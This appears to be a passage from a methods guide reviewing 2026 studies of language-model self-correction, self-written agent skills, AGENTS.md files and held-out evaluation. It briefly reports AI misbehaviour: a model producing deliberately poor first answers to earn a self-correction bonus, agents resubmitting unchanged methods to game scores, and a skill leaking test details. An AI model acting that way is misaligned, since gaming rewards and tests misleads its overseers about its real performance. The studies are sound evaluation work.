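Later work suggests that the design of the reward matters a great deal. In *MM-ReCoder* (2026), a model learned to write code that reproduces a chart. A bonus for self-correction led it to produce extremely poor first versions, which made the second versions look like large improvements. A different reward design taught it to revise. A tester should compare the revised answers with the first answers of a model that was not trained to self-correct, because the trained model's own first answers may be artificially bad.

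Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to produce much revision by itself. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) found that under standard training, at most 0.3% of samples from models that read images went from a wrong answer to a right one, even when the researchers inserted "Wait" to encourage the model to reconsider.

### When checking is easier than solving

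Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct an answer doesn't give the right one to begin with. A model that critiques its own answer will probably repeat its mistake, as a model that judges its own answers would. Models gain little from reviewing their answers and change many right answers to wrong ones, which supports this view.

One argument for self-correction is that some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding a number that satisfies an equation takes work, but anyone can put the number back in and see whether it fits. On such problems, a model could recognise its failures without outside help and make a second attempt only where it needs one.

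In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models on SAT, a task that involves setting a list of variables to true or false so that a long logical formula comes out true. SAT is an extreme case because finding such settings can be very hard, while checking them takes one pass through the formula.

| Model | First answer | After revision | Perfect checker, one fresh attempt |
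|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 99.9% |

The last column, which is not from the study, gives $1-(1-A)^2$, the accuracy a model would reach if a perfect checker found every failure and the model made one new, independent attempt at each, with all formulas equally hard. The models came close to that figure or passed it using only their own checks. Longer working on the second pass may have helped, but it wouldn't explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected nearly three-quarters of its wrong answers without making any right answer wrong.

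The same model's results were very different on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It first answered 11.0% of the questions correctly. After self-correction, it kept the right answer on 2.5% of the questions, changed a right answer to a wrong one on 8.5%, and changed a wrong answer to a right one on 11.0%. Its final score was 13.5%, and the pattern looks more like fresh guessing than correction. Across the parts of a mixed reasoning test, self-correction tended to help more where the answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). The researchers treat that figure as indicative because two language models rated how verifiable the answers were.

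The two views therefore lead to different predictions, which a trial can test. If a model can check its work, it should change wrong answers much more often than right ones, and the difference should be largest when the question contains the information needed to check the answer. It should also do better than the same number of independent attempts. Stav and colleagues provide the first kind of evidence, though without a voting arm, and Kumar and colleagues provide some of the second. Neither kind yet covers the strongest models of late 2026. The closest result is from Vasileva's correction pass, which improved GPT-5.5's results a little and left Claude Opus 4.7's unchanged.

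A task that is easy for a model to check is often easy for a program to check. A few lines of code can reliably verify a SAT solution, so a user who can run code should check answers that way and send only the failures back to the model.

Counting delivery records is poorly suited to intrinsic checking, because the only way to check a bare total is to count again. If the company's model claims to double-check its totals, the employee should save each list's total before and after the check, then count how many wrong totals the check corrected and how many correct totals it made wrong. She should also compare the revised totals with those from a comparison arm given the same budget.

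## What trials of self-written instructions have found

The company's model may offer to write a file on how to count delivery records and follow it from then on, instead of promising to count more carefully. This fixes one weakness of the "from now on" resolution, because a program can load the file into every later conversation. The claim is now that a model can write instructions for a kind of task, follow them, and do better than it would without them.

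Instructions that a model writes before it has tried a task may not help much, because they contain little that the model couldn't have used anyway. Writing them might still help the model recall relevant knowledge when it needs it, but it can't add facts that the model lacks.

### What a skill contains

Developers usually package such instructions as a skill, which is a folder of files. The main file, called SKILL.md, starts with a name and a one-line description, followed by the instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. A skill for the delivery records might contain:

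- a description, such as "How to count the records in a delivery file"
- instructions to skip the header line, treat an entry that runs over two lines as one record, and number each record before giving the total
- a short counting script, for agents that can run code

Agent programs such as Claude Code and Codex first show the model only the names and descriptions of the available skills. If one looks relevant, the agent opens the full instructions and then any other files it needs. This saves space in the context window, but the model may never read good instructions if their description is vague.

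### SkillsBench

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested skills on 84 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, manufacturing and software engineering. In February 2026, they reported results for three arms:

- no skill
- curated skills, which people had written or selected and then reviewed
- self-written skills, for which the prompt told the agent to work out what knowledge the task needed, write one to five skill documents, and then solve the task with them

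The researchers scored each attempt with test programs rather than a model's judgment. They ran five attempts per task in the first two arms and, for most models, three in the self-written arm.

A curated skill could easily give away the answer, so the rules barred skills from including file names from the task, exact commands that solve it, or expected outputs. An automated check looked for leaks, and the task instructions never mentioned which skill to use.

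| Model | No skill | Curated skills | Self-written skills | Effect of self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.3% | 48.7% | Not tested | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0% | 45.3% | 21.6% | −0.4 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6% | 44.7% | 25.0% | −5.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 44.5% | 32.0% | +1.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.6% | 41.2% | Not tested | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 31.8% | 15.2% | −2.1 points |
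| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 27.7% | 11.0% | 0.0 points |
| Average | 24.3% | 40.6% | 21.0% | |

Curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 points overall, and by 16.5 points on the five models that were also tested with self-written skills. Self-written skills lowered the average for those five models by 1.3 points, from 22.3% to 21.0%. The drop appears to be 3.3 points in the bottom row because the 24.3% average without skills includes both Gemini models, which had fairly high scores without skills and were not tested with self-written ones.

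The researchers also report how much of the possible improvement each model achieved:

$$g = \frac{\text{pass rate with skill} - \text{pass rate without}}{1 - \text{pass rate without}}.$$

Claude Opus 4.5's score rose by 23.3 points out of a possible 78, so $g$ is 29.9%. $g$ should be reported with the rise in points, because a rise from 90% to 95% and a rise from 10% to 55% both give a $g$ of 50%.

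The transcripts of the self-written arm showed two kinds of failure. Some agents recognised that they needed special knowledge but wrote instructions too vague to supply it, such as advice to use pandas, a common data-processing library, with no detail on how. On manufacturing and finance tasks, agents often did not recognise that they needed special knowledge and tried a general approach instead.

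#### Why curated skills did so well

A good curated skill supplies the missing detail. In one task, the agent has to use river flow records to find stations at risk of flooding. The skill specifies the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for this and shows how to fit it. In a later round of tests, the skill raised the pass rate from 1.9% to 68.5%.

The average gain of 16 points probably overstates the gain from an ordinary skill. The researchers took skills from the best quarter of those they had rated. Their benchmark skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 for quality, against 6.2 for public skills in general. They also required tasks to be much easier with a skill than without, and reviewers ran agents both ways before accepting a task. The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing skills, but it leaves out many of the tasks on which skills make no difference.

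The trial also had no placebo arm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain could come from the longer prompt, and they recommend testing irrelevant text of the same length. The self-written arm is a poor substitute because writing the skills also takes some of the agent's effort.

### The latest version

The latest version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 87 tasks and 18 configurations (combinations of a model and an agent program), with three attempts per task. Curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every configuration improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points, but skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 tasks.

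The evaluation company Vals AI ran the benchmark separately with other models and found a similar gain, reported in its own *SkillsBench* results (2026). In its September update, the average rose from 36.28% to 50.80%, and Claude Opus 5 went from 45.19% to 60.44%. The gain is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one set of runs, but it could still depend on the choice of tasks, since Vals AI used the same ones. Vals AI did not test self-written skills.

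For the latest version, the researchers repeated the self-written arm with three newer models and a different method. In one session, the model wrote the skills using a skill-writing guide from Anthropic and was told not to solve the task. In a second session, it attempted the task with those skills available.

| Model and agent program | No skill | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
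| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills now lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. That arm is missing 3 to 8 of its 261 runs per model, but even if all the missing runs had passed, each model would have scored at least about 7 points below its result without skills.

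It would be easy to conclude that newer models write worse instructions than older ones. The tasks and the method both changed between the two versions, however, and the transcripts point to several causes that have little to do with the quality of the writing:

- Many agents never used the skills. In 10 of 12 transcripts that the researchers read from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, opened or mentioned them.
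- Writing sometimes got in the way of the task. In Claude Code, both sessions ran within a single attempt. On a task that involved converting a 3D model, the writing session produced a correct file, left it in a temporary folder because it had instructions not to solve the task, and was still writing the skill when the log ended.
- Some skills contained confident mistakes. For a task about the mass of a 3D-printed part, the model's skill insisted that the measurements were in millimetres, and both attempts gave a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill warned against that assumption.
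- One clear success came from a leak. The writing session could see the environment in which the task would run, and its skill for repairing a web page named the faulty components and listed every element that the test program would check.

The researchers chose these transcripts because the arms differed sharply on those tasks, so the transcripts can't show how common each cause is. The 3D-printing example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because ten days after the runs the researchers changed that task's verifier to also accept answers based on millimetres.

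The unopened skills matter most for interpreting the table. The table shows that this way of writing and supplying skills did harm, but without a compliance check, readers can't know whether the harm came from bad instructions or from agents not reading them. Agents usually opened the curated skills, so the same programs could find a skill when it was set up properly.

### The cold-start objection

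*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, May 2026) raises a different objection. It calls the self-written arm of SkillsBench a "cold start" because the agent has to write its instructions before it has attempted the task or received any feedback. People seldom write good instructions that way. A colleague who writes a guide to counting delivery records has probably already counted some and miscounted an entry that ran to two lines.

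To test whether experience helps, Lei and colleagues built 180 tasks in 30 families, each requiring the same basic procedure within a family. An agent works through three learning tasks. After an attempt, another model call can write or revise a skill, using a summary of what the agent did and the verifier's feedback, including test results. The researchers then freeze the skills and give the agent three harder tasks from the same family.

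They ran ten models with several kinds of help. These are the average success rates on the harder tasks:

| What the agent could use | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 34.7% |
| Self-written skill, written before any attempt and never revised | 32.1% |
| Self-written skill, written after the first learning task and revised after later failures | 32.1% |
| Self-written skill, updated after every learning task | 35.1% |
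| Skill edited by people, never revised | 32.2% |
| Skill edited by people, updated after every learning task | 35.4% |
| Summaries of earlier attempts, with no skill | 37.6% |

Self-written skills helped little in this trial, even when agents could draw on experience and feedback. Skills that agents revised after failures did no better than skills written without either. Updating skills after every task worked better, but the average success rate was still only 0.4 percentage points higher than with no skills, or four extra successes in 900 attempts. Compared with having no skills, results for individual models ranged from a gain of 3.4 points to a loss of 2.3. Each model attempted only 90 new tasks, so even those differences amount to two or three tasks.

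The skills helped more on the tasks that the agents had learned from. Agents passed 40.1% of these tasks on the first attempt with no skill, and 44.1% when they repeated them with skills revised after failures. This gain did not carry over to new tasks.

In the last row, an agent that received summaries of its earlier attempts, which had not been turned into general advice, did better on average than an agent with any of the skills. Lei and colleagues conclude that writing the skill throws away details that would have been useful later. That is plausible, since a summary might record the exact command that worked, while a skill might contain only advice to "validate the output". But asking for more detail didn't solve the problem. When the researchers required each update to add or change a script, template or reference file, agents with the self-written skills scored 1.1 points lower than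 agents given nothing.

The skills in the two rows for human-edited skills started as drafts by a model, which people then refined but deliberately left with gaps for the agent to fill. Without revision, these skills lowered the success rate by 2.4 points, about as much as the self-written ones did. The study therefore gives little reason to think that models write worse skills than people do for these tasks. It may instead show that short, incomplete guides don't help much with such tasks, whoever writes them.

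Other researchers have since built systems that improve skills automatically, but their published scores are hard to compare. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which describes one such system, notes that two earlier ones, SkillRevise and CoEvoSkills, used different editions of the SkillsBench tasks. Of its own 87 tasks, 79 were also among the 86 that SkillRevise used, but some of those have new instructions or environments. A higher score for one system could therefore come from easier tasks. To avoid this, the researchers ran every method on the same 87 tasks, which is the minimum for a fair comparison.

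### Instruction files for code repositories

Many software developers add a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md to a project for a coding agent to read at the start of every session. The file typically describes how the project is organised and which commands run its tests. More than 60,000 public projects have one, and several agent programs have a command that makes the model write it.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They ran four models, each in a matching coding agent, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which draws on well-known projects, and 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written their own files. The second set let them compare having no file, a file written by the model, and the developers' file. Each agent attempted each task once per condition, and test programs checked the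 code.

| Change compared with no file | Model's file, SWE-bench Lite | Model's file, less familiar projects | Developers' file, less familiar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | −0.5 points | −2 points | +2.4 points |
| p-value | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Steps per task | +2.45 | +3.92 | +3.34 |
| Cost | +20% | +23% | +19% |

None of the three changes in success rate is statistically significant, but the extra cost is real money. On the less familiar projects, GPT-5.2 cost an average of $0.38 per task with no file, $0.57 with its own file and $0.54 with the developers' file. (The paper gives 19% as the largest increase for developers' files. Its cost table shows that 19% is the average, and that GPT-5.2's cost rose by 42%.)

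The developers' files outperformed the models' files in a direct comparison (p = 0.038). The paper's introduction gives the difference as 7%, but the changes in the table imply about 4.4 points. The result is consistent with SkillsBench, where instructions written by people also did better. But the gain from using the developers' files rather than no file could be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that those files were worth having.

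Unlike many of the agents in SkillsBench, these agents followed their instructions. They used a tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when their file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Agents with a file also ran more tests and read more of the code, which made the work longer but no more successful. Nearly all the files written by three of the four models contained an overview of the project, but agents with a file took at least as long to find the code they needed to change.

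Files written by stronger models did not reliably help either. When two weaker models used them instead of their own files, their success rates rose by 2 points on SWE-bench Lite and fell by 3 on the other set.

These results cover only projects in Python, a language models know well, and a file might help more with a less familiar language. The tests also can't measure whether code follows a team's conventions, which is one of the main reasons to write such a file. Gloaguen and colleagues still think short files are useful for stating requirements an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project.

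In a second trial, published in July as *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) removed each project's own file and gave the agent none of the information, all of it at once, or a hint about where to look it up. The handbook *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists both trials under "null or conflicting" results on the value of these files.

### What the curated skills had that the others lacked

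SkillsBench compares skills written by people with skills written by a model, but the two kinds were also prepared very differently. People wrote the curated skills from earlier experience of the work. Reviewers checked those skills for errors and, before accepting a task, ran agents with and without its skills to see whether they made a difference. The model wrote its own skills before attempting the task, and nobody corrected or tested them before they were used.

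In the AGENTS.md trial, the model similarly wrote its files without having tried any of the tasks or learned which of its statements would help. It could read the project's code first, so it had more information than a model starting an unfamiliar task with no background.

SkillEvolBench supplied experience and outside feedback, but on average these were not enough. Its protocol does not test each update. The model that writes the skill can leave it unchanged, but a new version does not have to outperform the old one, or no skill at all, before the agent uses it. The average probably includes some versions that helped and others that did harm.

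Experience, outside feedback and selection by measured results all seem worth having, but the evidence for them is uneven. The trials show fairly clearly that models do badly when they have none of the three. They also show that experience and feedback together can fail. It is reasonable to infer from how the curated skills were made that adding selection would make the difference, but none of these trials tested this by putting a model's own skills through the same process.

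The employee can run that test on the delivery records, with her program adding the text of the skill to the prompt.

1. The model counts 50 lists without a skill, and a program records each total beside the correct one.
2. The model reads its 50 answers and the correct totals, then writes three versions of the skill.
3. A program runs each version, and the question alone, on 100 other lists. She keeps the best version only if it beats the question alone by the margin she set in advance.
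4. The version she keeps goes into the main trial, on the 200 lists that nobody has used yet.

Two extra arms would make the result much more informative. In one, the model uses a skill it wrote before seeing any lists. If that skill works just as well, the experience added nothing. In the other, the prompt contains no skill, only a few of the model's earlier answers with the correct totals. If those examples work better, as they did on average in SkillEvolBench, she should save them and drop the instructions.

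A skill that passes its test may still fail when dozens of others are installed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a design for a new benchmark, notes that almost all the evidence on skills comes from agents that start with no memory and receive a skill picked by hand for the task. In practice, an agent has to choose among the installed skills and may have notes from earlier work. The planned benchmark will compare a hand-picked skill with a full library, with and without memory. Until there are results, a company with many skills should test a new one with the others installed and check the transcripts to see which skill the agent opened.

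## Testing whether the gain holds on new tasks and after revision

The employee's plan for a self-written skill uses 50 lists to write the skill, another 100 to choose between versions, and another 200 for the main trial. Scoring the skill on all 350 would give a narrower interval, but the score would probably be too high, because the skill would be partly fitted to the 150 lists used to write and choose it.

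### Development, selection and held-out tasks

| Set | Purpose | Problem with reporting its score as the result |
|---|---|---|
| Development tasks | Writing and revising the procedure | The procedure may fit details of these tasks |
| Selection tasks | Choosing between versions | The winning version is partly the luckiest one |
| Held-out tasks | One final measurement | None, if nobody has used them before |

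Machine-learning researchers call these the training, validation and test sets, and they use the same names in work on skills.

Picking the highest-scoring version inflates its score even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose three versions each have a true pass rate of 60%. On 100 lists, each score has a standard error of 4.9 points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the three will score about 64% on average, and the best of 150 such versions would score about 73%. On new lists, both winners would average about 60%.

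The held-out lists give a fair score only once. If the model revises the skill after seeing its errors on them, those 200 lists become development lists, and the revised skill has to be tested on new ones. The employee's program can generate more lists in seconds, but someone with a small set of expert-written tasks has to be more careful about when to use them.

Held-out tasks also need to differ from the development tasks in the ways that future tasks will. In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) had models write a skill from one example of a task, then tested the skill on several variants with different data, numbers or wording. The best method closed about 45% of the gap between having no skill and having one written by people. This result is more encouraging than those for self-written skills in SkillsBench and SkillEvolBench, but the variants kept the structure of the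 original task. The researchers also chose tasks that an agent usually failed without a skill, so the pass rate without one was only 10%, and a bad skill could not lower it much.

The employee's lists all come from one program, so even her held-out lists share the patterns it produces. If the company has several depots, she could make the test harder by holding out all the real files from one of them.

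### How a skill absorbs details of its tasks

Suppose every development file starts with two header lines, and the model writes "start numbering at line three" in its skill. That rule gives the right total for all of them, but a file from another depot has only one header line, so an agent that follows the skill skips the first record. The compliance log wouldn't reveal the fault, and neither would held-out lists from the same program.

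Revision can add more rules like this one, because each revision responds to the tasks that have just failed. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) found several such rules in skills that models had revised repeatedly. One skill specified column names and an output file as if every task had them. Another applied a checklist to every task, with no guidance on when it was relevant.

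To measure how much of an improvement carries over, Piao and colleagues compare two gains. If $a$ is the average score on a set of tasks,

$$G_{\text{train}} = a_{\text{train}}(\text{skill}) - a_{\text{train}}(\text{no skill}), \qquad G_{\text{test}} = a_{\text{test}}(\text{skill}) - a_{\text{test}}(\text{no skill}).$$

They call the difference, $G_{\text{test}} - G_{\text{train}}$, retention. It is zero when the whole gain carries over and negative when some of it disappears. Here are the figures for one method, EvoSkill, on tasks that involve editing spreadsheets:

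| | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| EvoSkill's final skill | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| Gain | 17.5 points | 2.5 points |

The score with the skill falls by 30 points between the two columns. Half of that fall also occurs without a skill because the test tasks are harder. Retention subtracts that half, which leaves −15 points.

### Five methods that revise skills

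The study tested five methods that repeatedly revise a skill after practice on training tasks, and a skill that the model wrote once and never revised. All used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The six benchmarks covered spreadsheets, software repair, clinical data analysis, bioinformatics, scientific visualisation and health questions. The study withheld the test tasks until each method had produced its final skill.

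The study produced 36 final skills, of which 21 improved the agent's performance on their training tasks. Five of those kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. Based on the study's scores, the average gain across the 21 skills was about 8.4 points on the training tasks and about 4.5 on the test tasks, so roughly half the improvement carried over. With 10 of the 36 skills, the agent scored lower on the test tasks than it did with no skill.

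The five successes were mostly small, and the largest training gain was 6.8 points. One skill led to just one more solved task out of 40 in training and one more out of 17 in testing.

Some of the loss would occur even if every skill were general, because some skills did well in training by luck, which doesn't carry over to new tasks. The results therefore show how much a training score can overstate performance on new tasks, but not how much of the loss comes from rules that fit only the training tasks.

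#### Two edits

Two edits from a SkillOpt run on data-analysis tasks show why the training score is a poor guide. SkillOpt is another of the five methods.

| Change to the skill | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Added general checks of required files and of row and column counts | +2.5 points | +10 points |
| Changed "create a summary file when required" to "always create one" (paraphrased) | +5 points | −5 points |

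Anyone choosing by training score would have preferred the second edit. Five points on 40 tasks is only two tasks, but the second edit is obviously flawed because it turns a rule that suited some of the training tasks into a rule for every task.

That fault is easy to see once the result is known. To test whether it can be seen beforehand, Piao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the skills by reading them, without running them. When they compared every pair of finished skills from the same benchmark, the skill it rated higher also scored higher on the test tasks in 108 of 126 pairs (86%). It did much worse on 45 proposed single edits, where its predictions had a rank correlation with the real change in test score of 0.39 on spreadsheets and about zero on data analysis. It rated both edits in the table as harmful.

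A judge can therefore help discard the worst of several finished skills, but the employee has to run each edit to find out whether it helps. She should also count repairs and breakages separately. One rule in the study accepts an edit only if it repairs more than twice as many selection tasks as it breaks. That rule would reject an edit that repaired eight lists and broke five, even though it raises the total by three.

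#### A proposed remedy

That rule is part of the researchers' own method, GSO, which keeps only a general guide to writing skills. For each new task, the model uses the guide to write a new skill and discards that skill afterwards. GSO had the best test score on all six benchmarks, beating the best existing method by 4.3 to 22.5 points.

There are good reasons to wait for other teams to confirm this. On each test task, GSO gets an extra model call to write the skill and, unlike the other methods, may retry once after checking its output. The researchers did not compare the methods on an equal budget. They also built two of the six benchmarks and set up a third.

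GSO's gains are also puzzling because, on five of the six benchmarks, they were 12 to 20 points larger on the test tasks than on the training tasks. If GSO only prevented skills from fitting their training tasks too closely, the two gains should be about equal. Something else probably contributes, but the study doesn't separate the possible causes.

### Rewriting a skill without feedback

Those methods at least had results from training tasks to guide them. In everyday use, someone may just ask a model to tidy up or improve a skill. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what this does to skills written by experts. They gave each of six models a skill and a one-sentence topic, and told it to find problems and improve the text. The model then kept revising its own latest version, for thirty rounds in all, without attempting a task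 or seeing a score. Agents built on the same model then used the rewritten skills.

On the SkillsBench tasks, the average pass rate was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. One model did slightly better after the first rewrite, but by the thirtieth all six had lost between 10 and 23 points. On a set of logic questions, models did no better with the rewritten skills than with no skill, and on medical calculations they did slightly worse.

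Most of these figures come from one run per task, but the decline is too consistent to be chance. In 16 repeats of the whole SkillsBench comparison with GPT-5.6 Luna, the rewritten skills did worse every time.

#### Which content disappeared

Guo and colleagues suspected that rewriting made each skill more like what the model would have written anyway. To test this, they had each model write ten skills from the topic alone. They then split the expert's skill into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code, and counted how many of the model's ten skills contained each item.

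After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten self-written skills survived, compared with 23.1% of the items that appeared in none. A language model judged whether each item had survived, but a second model found a similar gap on a sample. When the judge compared an original skill with an exact copy, it reported no losses.

This pattern is worrying because people write skills largely to supply what the model doesn't already know. In the counting skill, any model might advise "number each record", but the instruction to treat an entry that runs over two lines as one record comes from someone who knows the files, so a rewrite would probably drop it.

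The researchers then put lost items back into the rewritten skills. These are average pass rates across the six models:

| Skill | SkillsBench | Logic questions | Medical calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| Restored: lost items found in at least one self-written skill | 30.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Restored: lost items found in none | 34.5% | 80.4% | 83.1% |
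| Restored: all lost items | 35.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SkillsBench, restoring the items that the model never wrote itself recovered 8.8 points, twice as much as restoring the others. But rewriting had also removed roughly 1.8 times as many of those items as of the others, based on the study's loss rates, so the comparison doesn't show that each of them matters more.

The researchers ran two further tests to help settle this. In the first, they deleted equal numbers of words from the original skills and ran two models with the shortened versions. Deleting items the model never wrote itself lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points, whereas deleting other items left it about the same (+0.6). This difference amounts to only a few tasks out of 87. It was much larger in the second test, which used written policies for customer-service agents. After thirty rewrites, GPT-5.6 Luna had a pass rate of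 25.6%. Restoring the items it never wrote itself raised this to 48.2%, while restoring the others gave 23.2%.

Outside feedback seems to help. Zhong and colleagues found that skills improved over several rounds when an outside teacher answered the agent's questions, but not when the agent only reviewed its own attempts. Before the employee accepts a rewritten skill, she should compare it with the old one item by item, run both on the selection lists and keep the old file.

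### Learning over a long sequence of tasks

An agent in regular use meets one task after another and may learn from each, with no separate periods for practice and testing. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law, finance and healthcare, ordered so that earlier tasks might help with later ones. After each task, the agent received feedback from the evaluator and could create or change skills. In the comparison runs, the agent started every task afresh.

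Working through the sequence of tasks helped in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, and the average score rose by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent had not seen any of the tasks before attempting them, so this is evidence that the gain carries over to later tasks.

The skills may have had little to do with it. For two models and three fields, the researchers added an arm in which the agent kept its earlier work and the feedback but couldn't write skills:

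| What the agent kept from earlier tasks | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.469 |
| Earlier work and feedback | 0.585 |
| Earlier work, feedback and its own skills | 0.582 |

An agent that credited its improvement to its growing library of skills would therefore probably be wrong. The averages don't show that skills tended to help where an answer had to match exactly, while agents without skills usually did better on open-ended questions. The feedback may also have taught the agents what form of answer the evaluator rewarded, which would be less useful elsewhere. We shouldn't expect as much improvement from an agent that gets no reliable feedback in daily use.

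### Automated researchers with a held-out test

A much larger project shows how to keep the three sets of tasks apart when an agent tries many methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise ways to retrain smaller models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery of the user's opinions. The project faced the same question of whether an improvement holds on new tests, although these behaviours aren't capability limits.

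For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names and saw their own scores, but not the test questions. The researchers measured what share of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, the same measure as $g$ in SkillsBench. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would get 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

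The researchers hid one further benchmark per failure from the agents. For all ten failures, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test. For the final test they used Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods improved the Petri results for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

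Methods that the agents developed on only one benchmark did not transfer well, so the employee has good reason to take her development lists from more than one source.

#### The comparison with human researchers

Anthropic, where two of the study's three authors work, reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages the proposals of six people. Anthropic describes the agents' lead over the best human proposal as only 20%. These scores also come from the benchmarks on which the agents were trying to improve, not from the hidden ones.

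Anthropic does not treat the human and agent results as directly comparable. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents could work for up to 48 hours, and their result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it partly reflects luck. A fairer trial would give people the same chance to test and revise, then score both groups on tasks that neither had used.

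Some agents tried to exploit that luck by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those were resubmissions of this kind. None of the 39 became a reported result. The employee could catch the same trick by having her program log every run, including repeats of an unchanged skill.

### When to test again

A gain on held-out tasks applies to the model, tools and tasks in the trial. If any of these changes, the employee needs at least a short new trial.

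A new model version can make a procedure unnecessary. If the baseline rises from 40% to 95%, there is little left for numbering to fix, but it still adds hundreds of lines of output per file. The compliance check also needs repeating, because the new version might follow the same instructions differently, for example by stopping the numbered list early.

New tools can have the same effect. Once the model can run code, an instruction to number every record by hand may keep it from using a reliable line-counting program. A command in the skill can also stop working when a tool changes.

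Longer tasks need a separate test, because a gain can disappear as tasks grow, which happened in Zhang's multiplications. If the company's files grow from 400 records to 2,000, the result from the smaller files doesn't show that the gain still holds.

A result for one model also doesn't establish anything about another. In Singh's study, the same prompt raised one model's score and lowered another's. Having a stronger model write the skills isn't a safeguard either, since Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models did not reliably write better ones. When Guo and colleagues had two models swap their rewritten skills, both still did worse than with the expert's originals.

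The new trial can be small if the original gain was large, since about 53 lists are usually enough to detect a gain of 20 points. Confirming her 15-point margin or her 5% limit on failures takes more lists.

She should rerun the baseline alongside the new tests instead of comparing their results with the old 40%. In Guo and colleagues' study, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 52.9% over repeated runs with the experts' original skills, but scored 44.8% with the same skills in another batch. Someone who tested a new skill in that second batch and compared its score with 52.9% could have blamed the new skill for an eight-point drop that also occurred with the original ones.
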